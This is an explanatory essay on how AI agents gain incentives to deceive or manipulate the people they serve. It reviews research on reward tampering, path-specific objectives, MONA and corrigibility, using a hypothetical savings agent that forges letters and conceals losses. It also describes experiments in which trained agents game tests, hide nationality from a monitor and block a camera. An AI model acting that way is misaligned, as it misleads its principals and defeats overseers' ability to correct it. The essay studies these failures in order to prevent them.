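If the agent can change the person, the designer has to decide which version of the person should judge the results. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained for her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

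The person's cognitive state at step t is θ_t, and R_θ is the rating someone in state θ would give a step. The real-time objective rates each step using the person's state at that step (θ = θ_t) and adds up the ratings. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the agent can raise this total by converting him. The initial objective uses θ₀ for every step, and the final objective uses the last state. Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others.

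To see how each treats total deception, consider a savings client who is not deceived at first and would object to forged letters if they knew about them. The client rates each month according to what they believed at the start of that month, and the deception is never exposed.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Would total deception score well? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Yes, over a long enough horizon | Rewards making the person easier to please |
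| Final | The person at the end | Yes, even over a short horizon | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person at the start | No, unless they were already deceived | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the agent | No, if they would have stayed undeceived | Gives up improvements that only the agent could bring |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | No, the constraint forbids it | Also forbids teaching, and may leave only inaction |
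| Myopic | The person now, about the immediate step | Starting it, no; continuing it, yes | A less capable agent that may still serve clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | No, if that version knows the truth | Someone has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No, if any version prefers inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, first keeps only the policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as having the agent do nothing. It then selects one that no other policy beats for one version of the person without being worse for another. A forged letter fails the first step because the version of the client who has not been deceived objects to it. But the same rule would stop Diana's personal trainer from ever nudging her to exercise, because her tired self objects.

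The final objective carries the greatest risk of total deception, because the client, once deceived, also judges the month when the agent set up the fraud. Carroll and colleagues consider it the closest match to standard RLHF for language models, in which raters compare outputs after reading them. It also resembles rating advice in hindsight, which fails in the same way if the client is still deceived at the end.

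### Lock-in

An agent with the initial objective can gain by preventing a change that the person would otherwise make, even though it can't gain by changing the standards used to judge it. Suppose a developer learns a client's wishes after an earlier adviser has convinced the client that the account holds $105,000. The client rates reassuring letters highly and alarming ones badly. The agent then has reason to keep sending reassuring letters, even after a friend has persuaded the client to look into the account. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning the client's wishes every year might not help, because a client whose belief the agent has preserved would express the same wishes again.

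They also imagine a robot that helps a person in the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the player comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At first the player enjoys only delivering soup, which requires a plate, and gets 1 point of enjoyment per delivery. A player who enjoyed only placing onions could get 3 points per soup, one for each onion. A robot with the real-time objective therefore has reason to block the plates until the player takes up onions. A robot with the initial objective has reason to stop the player from ever placing an onion, even when placing one would help the team, because the player might start to like it.

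An agent with the initial objective can even push a person away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it and rates every step at −10. An agent that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one.

### Choosing an informed judge

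For the deceived client, the obvious judge is the person they would be if they knew the truth. The privileged objective with this informed self as the judge would deter total deception, because the informed client would condemn the forged letters no matter how content the deceived client was.

But the designer has to decide in advance that this self has authority, because the ratings can't establish it. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob's natural self should prevail and so should Diana's energised self, any rule that uses only the numbers must get one of them wrong, since their numbers are identical. A fuller description could distinguish the two cases, but someone would still have to decide which details matter.

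Philosophers have proposed ideal judges, such as an observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Firth (1952), whom Carroll and colleagues cite, even required the observer to be omniscient. No developer can collect ratings from such a person, so developers would have to infer the observer's views from the feedback of ordinary people. That requires a theory of how the feedback goes wrong, which the agent in the room with the window lacked.

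A better-informed judge doesn't prevent all unwanted influence either. If the designer gives authority to the version of Derek who wants to be a poet, the agent will turn him into someone who hates poetry.

### Closing the routes through the person's mind

Another approach leaves open what the person should believe or want, and instead stops the agent from gaining by changing it. A diagram of the savings agent's situation shows how this could work. It has four nodes:

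- A, the agent's action
- S, the state of the account and the rest of the world
- Z, the client's mind
- R, the agent's score

Arrows run from A to both S and Z, because the agent makes trades and writes reports. An arrow from Z to S represents the client's withdrawals, and one from S to Z represents what the client learns from the results. Finally, arrows run to R from S and, if the client's opinion counts, from Z. The agent may have reason to control Z if some route along the arrows leads from A through Z to R. Two of these routes matter most:

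- A → Z → R: a false report makes the client approve.
- A → Z → S → R: a false report stops the client from selling, which changes the balance.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the first route. In their running example, an agent gets 1 point for every diamond it brings to a goal area and loses 1 for every rock. It can also step on a switch that makes rocks worth 1 point. With the switch on, a diamond and two rocks score 3, so an ordinary agent steps on it. Under *current-reward optimisation*, the agent instead judges all future states by the reward function it has now. It therefore values the same pile at 1 − 2 = −1 and gains nothing by stepping on the switch.

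The agent can plan this way only if it can evaluate its present reward function on states it has not visited. This may be easy if the reward function is a computer program. If the reward function is the client's judgement, the agent must know how the client would rate the true state of the account, rather than the state described in the report.

The design also has to specify how the agent expects to behave after someone changes its reward function. If it knows that its future actions will follow the new function, it has reason to prevent the change, even when its developers want to correct a mistake. If it plans as though all its future actions will serve the current function, it has no reason to tamper with that function or resist correction, but it may start something that nobody can stop later. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that launches an unstoppable diamond-making process, even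 though it can predict that people will want no more diamonds after the first million. A savings agent of this type might sign an irrevocable thirty-year contract just before the client changes their mind.

The argument assumes that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world. This assumption fails for a client whose beliefs determine whether they sell, because the second route in the diagram remains open.

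### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to close both routes. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily do harm there. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that reach the score without passing through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action ā and scores every other action a by

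U(a, Z_ā)

Here Z_ā is the state of mind the person would have had if the agent had taken the default action ā. The calculation includes the real effects of the trades in a, but assumes the client responds as though the agent had done ā. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control the delicate state.

After the March fall, an honest report had a 40 per cent chance of making the client sell at $92,000. If the default action is to send a plain and accurate statement, the expected August balances are:

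| How the agent scores its report | Honest report | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | $96,800 | $100,000 |
| Path-specific objective | $96,800 | $96,800 |

The agent no longer gains anything from concealment, and if concealment takes any extra effort, honesty scores higher. The same reasoning applies to total deception. In the earlier model, the monthly gain g came from the client's false belief. With g at zero, the agent would spend effort setting up and maintaining the deception and gain nothing from it over any horizon.

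However, the agent also loses some reasons to be honest. The penalty L came from a client who discovered the lie and dismissed the agent. That effect also depends on what the client believes, so a path-specific objective leaves it out, and the agent has no incentive to avoid being caught.

Under the path-specific objective, the agent also gains nothing by giving useful information. Suppose it expects the fund to keep falling, to $80,000. An honest report then leads to 0.4 × 92,000 + 0.6 × 80,000 = $84,800 on average, and concealment leads to $80,000. Honesty scores $4,800 higher under the ordinary objective, but both reports score $84,800 under the path-specific one. If the true report takes slightly more work to write, the agent won't write it. The designer would have to reward accuracy separately.

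The protection also depends on which parts of the world the designer treats as delicate. If the score is based on the number on the client's statement, and the designer has put the statement in S, the agent can still gain by forging the statement, without having to change what the client believes or wants. The designer would also have to treat the letters, reports and websites that inform the client as delicate.

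Z_ā is also hard to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't determine path-specific effects beyond a single step. Nobody can observe how the client would have reacted to an honest statement in March while living through the consequences of a false one. The agent therefore needs a causal model of the client, and errors in that model can restore the incentive. If the model wrongly treats a response as unrelated to the client's beliefs, the agent can gain by provoking that response.

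### Having no incentive is different from having no influence

An agent with no reason to change a person may still change them a great deal. Suppose a savings agent has a path-specific objective, so it gains nothing from what its clients believe. It can send them either a clear one-page summary or forty pages of raw figures, and it sends the figures because they take less computing time. As a result, most clients stop reading, and many go on believing that their money is safe when it is not.

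Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect, so they add a third condition: the state should be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. Proving that a system is stable remains an open problem.

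A client's belief about a bank balance seems less stable than this. If the savings agent is the client's main source of information, no other influences counteract the agent's, and even a careless omission can leave a false belief in place for years.

Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how the person develops, compared with doing nothing. An agent rewarded only for behaving randomly would have such an incentive if random behaviour changed people. They argue that the narrower definition assumes side effects are usually harmless, and point out that the simulated recommender system Farquhar and colleagues tested did not appear stable.

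The broader definition covers the forty-page report, but it also covers good teaching. Forbidding all influence gives the constrained real-time objective from the table. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this objective allowed was doing nothing or the nearest equivalent.

### Does a ban on misleading people presuppose values?

To avoid these difficulties, the designer might permit influence but forbid the agent to mislead anyone, a rule nobody could obey literally because almost any statement makes some of the listener's beliefs more accurate and others less so. Suppose the fund rose last quarter but fell over the year, and the savings agent truthfully reports only the quarterly rise. The client's confidence that the fund rose last quarter goes from 50 to 100 per cent, which removes an error of 0.5. But their confidence that it rose over the year also goes up, from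 50 to 80 per cent, which adds an error of 0.3.

If both beliefs matter equally, the statement has brought the client closer to the truth by 0.2. If the year matters twice as much to them, the statement has moved them further away, because 2 × 0.3 is more than 0.5. A workable rule would be "never mislead people about things that matter to them", but an agent can follow it only if it knows what those things are. The agent therefore has to solve part of the problem of learning human values before it can tell what counts as deception.

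An agent could also satisfy a narrow ban and still do harm. True statements can be very persuasive when presented in the right order, even if no one planned the persuasion. If developers generate many plans and keep the ones people approve of, they select for plans that sound appealing as well as plans that are good. People can also approve of something harmful without being lied to, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering that this would include his food.

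One response is that people with an honest and very capable AI system would use it carefully. They could begin by asking which questions they would regret asking, and how to avoid being led astray by the answers. This would probably prevent many mistakes like Midas's. But the system's answer would depend on what it predicts they would regret, so they would still be relying on its understanding of their values.

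The objection is weaker for false beliefs than for changed tastes, because people can check a belief against the facts. In the window example, the video made the person like fresh air, and no measurement can show whether that was a mistake. But the pollution figures gave them an exaggerated fear, which anyone with a reliable estimate of the health risk could correct. Similarly, the savings account holds $90,000 no matter what the client wants or which version of the client is judging.

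A designer could use this difference by treating beliefs and tastes separately. Carroll and colleagues mention that every step could be rated as the person would rate it if their beliefs were correct. The deceived client's approval would then not count, and the designer would not have to decide whether the client ought to prefer safe investments to risky ones. But Carroll and colleagues caution that separating beliefs from preferences is very difficult in practice, and that any attempt still involves value judgements.

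Some of those judgements are easy. A designer doesn't need a complete theory of human values to know that savings clients care how much money they have. A rule against misleading people about a short list of such facts would cover the forged letters, though not every selective report. Enforcing the rule is harder, because someone has to compare the client's belief with the true balance. In total deception the client can't do this, so the check has to come from a source the agent doesn't control.

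## Do short planning horizons or step-by-step approval remove the incentive?

To deceive a client totally, an agent must accept a loss now for an advantage that it gains over years. An agent that considers only the next month, or only its next action, has no reason to accept that loss. A developer might therefore limit how far ahead the agent plans, which doesn't require a model of the client's mind.

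### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether longer horizons make unwanted influence more or less likely. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- **More kinds of influence become possible.** If a form of influence takes at least N steps, an agent with a horizon shorter than N cannot carry it out during training, so it never learns that the influence pays. A savings agent trained on one month at a time would not discover a scheme that takes a year to set up.
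- **Slow influence becomes worth its cost.** The agent may be able to influence someone quickly but need longer to recover the cost. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist takes one step, but it benefits the agent only over three steps or more.
- **Delayed costs begin to count.** Clickbait does best over a single step because the user's disillusionment comes later.

A shorter horizon therefore prevents some kinds of influence and makes others more attractive. In the earlier cost model, honesty was best for horizons of 3 to 57 months, but only because total deception was expensive. If the client had already handed over their mail and calls, no horizon under 28 years would have made the agent honest. An agent may also have many clients at once, and a horizon that is safe for one may not be safe for another.

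A very short horizon also makes the agent less useful. An agent that counts only this month's gains would never pay a fee in January to get better returns from March onward. Designs with short horizons therefore need another source of foresight.

### Agents that serve short-term preferences

In Christiano's proposal, an *act-based agent* serves what its user wants from it in the near future, instead of pursuing a distant goal on the user's behalf. The foresight comes from the user, whose near-term wants can still reflect long-term plans. People want to gain resources, understand their situation and stay in control because these will help with whatever they want later. They also want the agent to be *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown and doesn't deceive the people who might correct it.

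A forged letter in January frustrates the client's wish to know in January how much money they have. The harm is immediate, so an act-based agent can take it into account without looking thirty years ahead.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that people can be badly wrong about what control is. Someone might be persuaded by their AI system's argument and lose control without realising it. They might also overlook a valuable resource and never ask for it. Dai doubted that an agent serving such mistaken ideas would help people reach their long-term goals, especially in competition with AI systems that had a better understanding.

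Christiano replied that he means the preferences people would hold on reflection, not the ones they express when asked. A deceived client will say they feel well informed if asked, but on reflection they want to *be* well informed. He added that a preference for staying in control only makes sense on this reading, because users can't always tell whether they are in control.

This reply creates a new problem, because an agent might conclude that the user, after enough thought, would want it to keep running, and so resist the user's actual attempt to switch it off. Christiano accepted that an act-based agent is corrigible only if the user would, on reflection, want it to be, and suggested that developers might require corrigibility in every case as a safeguard. He expected a well-calibrated agent to be right on average when it overrides what the user says. But the agent must first be trying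 to do the right thing, and he thought the main way the approach would go wrong was that the agent would not be.

Another objection is that "short-term preferences" covers very different things. Some are narrow, such as the savings client wanting a report by Friday, and the user can easily check whether the agent has satisfied them. Others are broad, such as wanting flexible influence over the future, and an agent has to serve these to compete with less scrupulous systems. Keeping the client well informed, for example, requires the agent to judge which facts matter to them, and a ban on misleading people runs into the same difficulty.

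### One step at a time, with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get the foresight from an overseer who scores each step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + expected later rewards

A MONA agent instead learns to choose the action with the highest value of

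r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The action's score does not depend on what actually happens later.

In the cost model, taking control of the client's mail and calls scored −20 at the start and brought gains later. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon favours taking control. Under MONA, that first step scores −20 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no benefit in it gives 0, so the agent leaves the mail alone. This works even if the overseer never detects or imagines the fraud, whereas penalties for deception work only if someone discovers it.

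Farquhar and colleagues define *reward hacking* as earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. They call it multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Using a causal influence diagram, they prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, its immediate reward and its current approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

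### Three experiments

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

**Writing tests.** The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then a program. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

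In the nationality experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, the model rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based only on the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Both methods kept the monitor's penalties for mentioning nationality below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality.

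One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The ordinarily trained model's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary stressed how little money she had left. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its score.

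In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality only indirectly. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention it before this training, which fits Smith and colleagues' guess that the behaviour was more habit than strategy.

In the Camera Dropbox experiment, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. Blocking the camera therefore raises its total score if doing so takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. With less accurate approval,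 the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizon it could still do so without blocking the camera.

Blocking the camera resembles total deception because the agent cuts off the evidence that would end its gains. But the grid contains no person with beliefs, and the two experiments with language models lasted only two steps each. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the difference between MONA and ordinary training on the same grid and adds ways to learn the approval itself.

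MONA limits performance because the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and understood that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. In the experiments, the MONA agents gave up only rewards they could have earned by cheating, so the tests provide little evidence of how many good plans the method would lose. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

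### Why approval should not depend on results

An overseer might want to improve their forecasts by checking what happens next. To test this, the researchers used a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, to make the loan decision from each summary. They used the outcome as the approval score. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to these hints. Reward hacking returned even though the agent was still optimising a single step.

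Liang and colleagues made shopping chatbots more honest by using hindsight ratings, which showed raters what happened after a purchase. But an agent scored this way has a reason to shape the later evidence. A client who rates January's savings report in June will judge it by the letters that arrive in between, so an agent that handles the mail has a reason to forge them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer ratings based on foresight, and would use other methods against lies that take only one step. Hindsight seems better for a chatbot selling televisions, which can't alter the television after the sale, but foresight is safer for an agent that controls the client's mail.

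Better forecasters can also lead the overseer to reward hidden behavior. If the overseer sets approval by the price in a prediction market, traders might notice the agent's hidden hints about nationality and correctly predict that the agent will score well. The price would rise, and the overseer would reward the hints without knowing they existed.

### If the overseer is already deceived

The client might also be the overseer. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the account holds $105,000 when it holds $90,000, and they want to give 1 point for a correct report and −1 for a false one. Since they can judge a report only by what they believe, the average approval is:

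- for a report of $90,000: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8
- for a report of $105,000: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

MONA can remove the agent's reason to set up a deception for later gain. But once the overseer believes a falsehood, such as a wrong figure, the agent gets more approval for repeating it than for correcting it, even if the agent doesn't plan ahead.

The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the step they are judging. An overseer who would otherwise see no point in redirecting the bank's letters might give the step 25 points if the agent claimed it would prevent identity theft. The step would then score −20 + 25 = 5.

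Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, point out that even an agent seeking only immediate approval has a reason to tamper with the overseer's brain. One remedy is to have the overseer judge a proposal before the agent carries it out. But the overseer needs information about the proposal, and that information can be persuasive. For example, an agent might propose to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer can't predict the novel's effects without reading the draft, but may be won over by reading it. If overseers reject everything they can't assess, the agent is limited to actions with simple and immediate benefits.

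A developer could replace the client as scorer with a second overseer who has direct access to the bank's records. The second overseer would give the accurate report 1 point and the false one −1. The approach works only as long as the agent does not control what the second overseer sees.

### An agent that accepts correction

If an agent would earn nothing more after its client replaced it, the agent has a reason to hide anything that might lead the client to replace it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to remove this reason without making the agent less capable.

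Suppose the savings agent can earn 10 by completing its plan. An honest report would make the client change the agent's goal, leaving it with 0 by its present goal. Concealment costs 1 but prevents the change, so the agent conceals and gets 9. The transformation has three parts:

1. The agent can refuse any change to its goal at no cost. By its original goal, it would then do best to report honestly and refuse the change.
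2. The developer scores each action by the total reward the agent would be predicted to earn if it refused all changes, whether or not it actually refuses.
3. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting changes, and it counts only the score for its current action.

With δ = 0.5, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, refuse the change | 10 | 10 |
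| Report honestly, accept the change | 0 | 10.5 |
| Conceal, refuse any change | 9 | 9 |
| Conceal, accept any change | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent now does best by reporting honestly and accepting the change.

The proof assumes that, under the original goal, the goal's own survival matters only as a means to something else. To show that performance does not suffer, Hudson also assumes that the world responds to the agent the same way whatever the agent's goal is, apart from whether a change takes effect. Blocking a change must also require some sacrifice from the agent, because the transformed goal doesn't discourage blocking that requires none.

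If the developer uses the same predicted reward whether the agent accepts or refuses, the bonus always makes accepting the better choice, even if the prediction is wrong. But the agent would conceal if the prediction overvalued concealment by 2, because concealing and accepting would then score 11.5.

Hudson tested the method on a grid where an agent received a legitimate shutdown signal on its way to a goal 90 per cent of the time. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent shut down in 89 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 92 per cent in another. Agents trained in four other ways, including one with a large reward for shutting down, shut down in less than 10 per cent of cases. In a second task, where agents collected fruit, a large reward for accepting changes worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful.

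The transformation deals with only one motive for deception. Hudson says that any reason to keep people informed has to come from the original goal. After the March fall, the agent had a reason to conceal the loss because an informed client might sell. The agent can't stop that sale by refusing a change to its goal, so its predicted reward is still $3,200 higher if it conceals the loss.

The transformation also protects less against total deception than MONA does, even though both agents optimise one step at a time. MONA's approval covers only benefits the overseer can foresee. Hudson's score is a prediction of all the reward the agent would get under its original goal, so if taking over the client's mail today would bring reward in ten years, today's score includes that reward. The agent would accept correction, but a deceived client is unlikely to request it.

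### Short training episodes and short-sighted agents

Xu and Hubinger distinguish *myopic training*, which rewards only immediate results, from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent cares only about immediate results. Myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. For example, language models that learn to predict one word or part of a word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs. A model with a hidden long-term goal could also get the same scores in every short episode as a short-sighted model.

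Even an agent that cares only about the present might sometimes act as though it cared about the future. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 points from it in the next. A short-sighted agent should normally press it, but it may refrain if it believes that its predecessor was a copy that reasons as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, which leaves it with 0.

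In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past the thousandth. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might deceive its developers for an immediate benefit. These are thought experiments about agents that reason in unusual ways, but they show that a one-step horizon doesn't rule out all deceptive behaviour.

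Training can also be less short-sighted than it looks. Suppose a developer rewards each savings report separately, but compares several versions of the agent every quarter and keeps the one that has lost the fewest clients. This selects for agents whose reports keep clients invested over months, even if some of those reports are false. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Tests like the button can catch an agent that plans ahead, but an agent might pass every test and still plan ahead in other situations. To rule that out, developers would have to inspect how the agent reasons, and they don't yet have a precise definition of myopic cognition to check against.

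### A long deception made of approved steps

Even if the agent is short-sighted and the client overseeing it starts with accurate beliefs, a long deception could develop through steps that each seem worth approving.

Five sources might each have an independent 5 per cent chance per month of exposing a false report: the bank's letters, its phone calls, the online account, the tax forms and the client's accountant. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given month is 23 per cent. In January the agent offers to open the letters, and the client agrees. The chance of exposure falls to 19 per cent. Over the next four months the agent takes over the calls, the online account, the tax forms and the correspondence with the accountant, and the chance falls to 14, 10, 5 and then 0 per cent. No step lowers it by more than about five percentage points, and each one saves the client work.

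In June the agent mistakenly reports a balance that is too high. None of the five sources can now correct the mistake, and the client believes the figure and so approves of later reports that agree with it. The false belief can last for years, although neither the agent nor the client planned a deception.

MONA makes this less likely than ordinary training does, because the agent gains nothing in January from being able to mislead the client in June. Farquhar and colleagues also advise making each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. But here the steps do harm in combination, and smaller steps would make each loss of evidence even easier to overlook.

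Before approving each request, the client could instead ask how they would detect a false report afterward. By the fifth request, they would have no way to do so. A simpler rule is to choose one source of information at the start, such as the accountant, that the agent may never handle.
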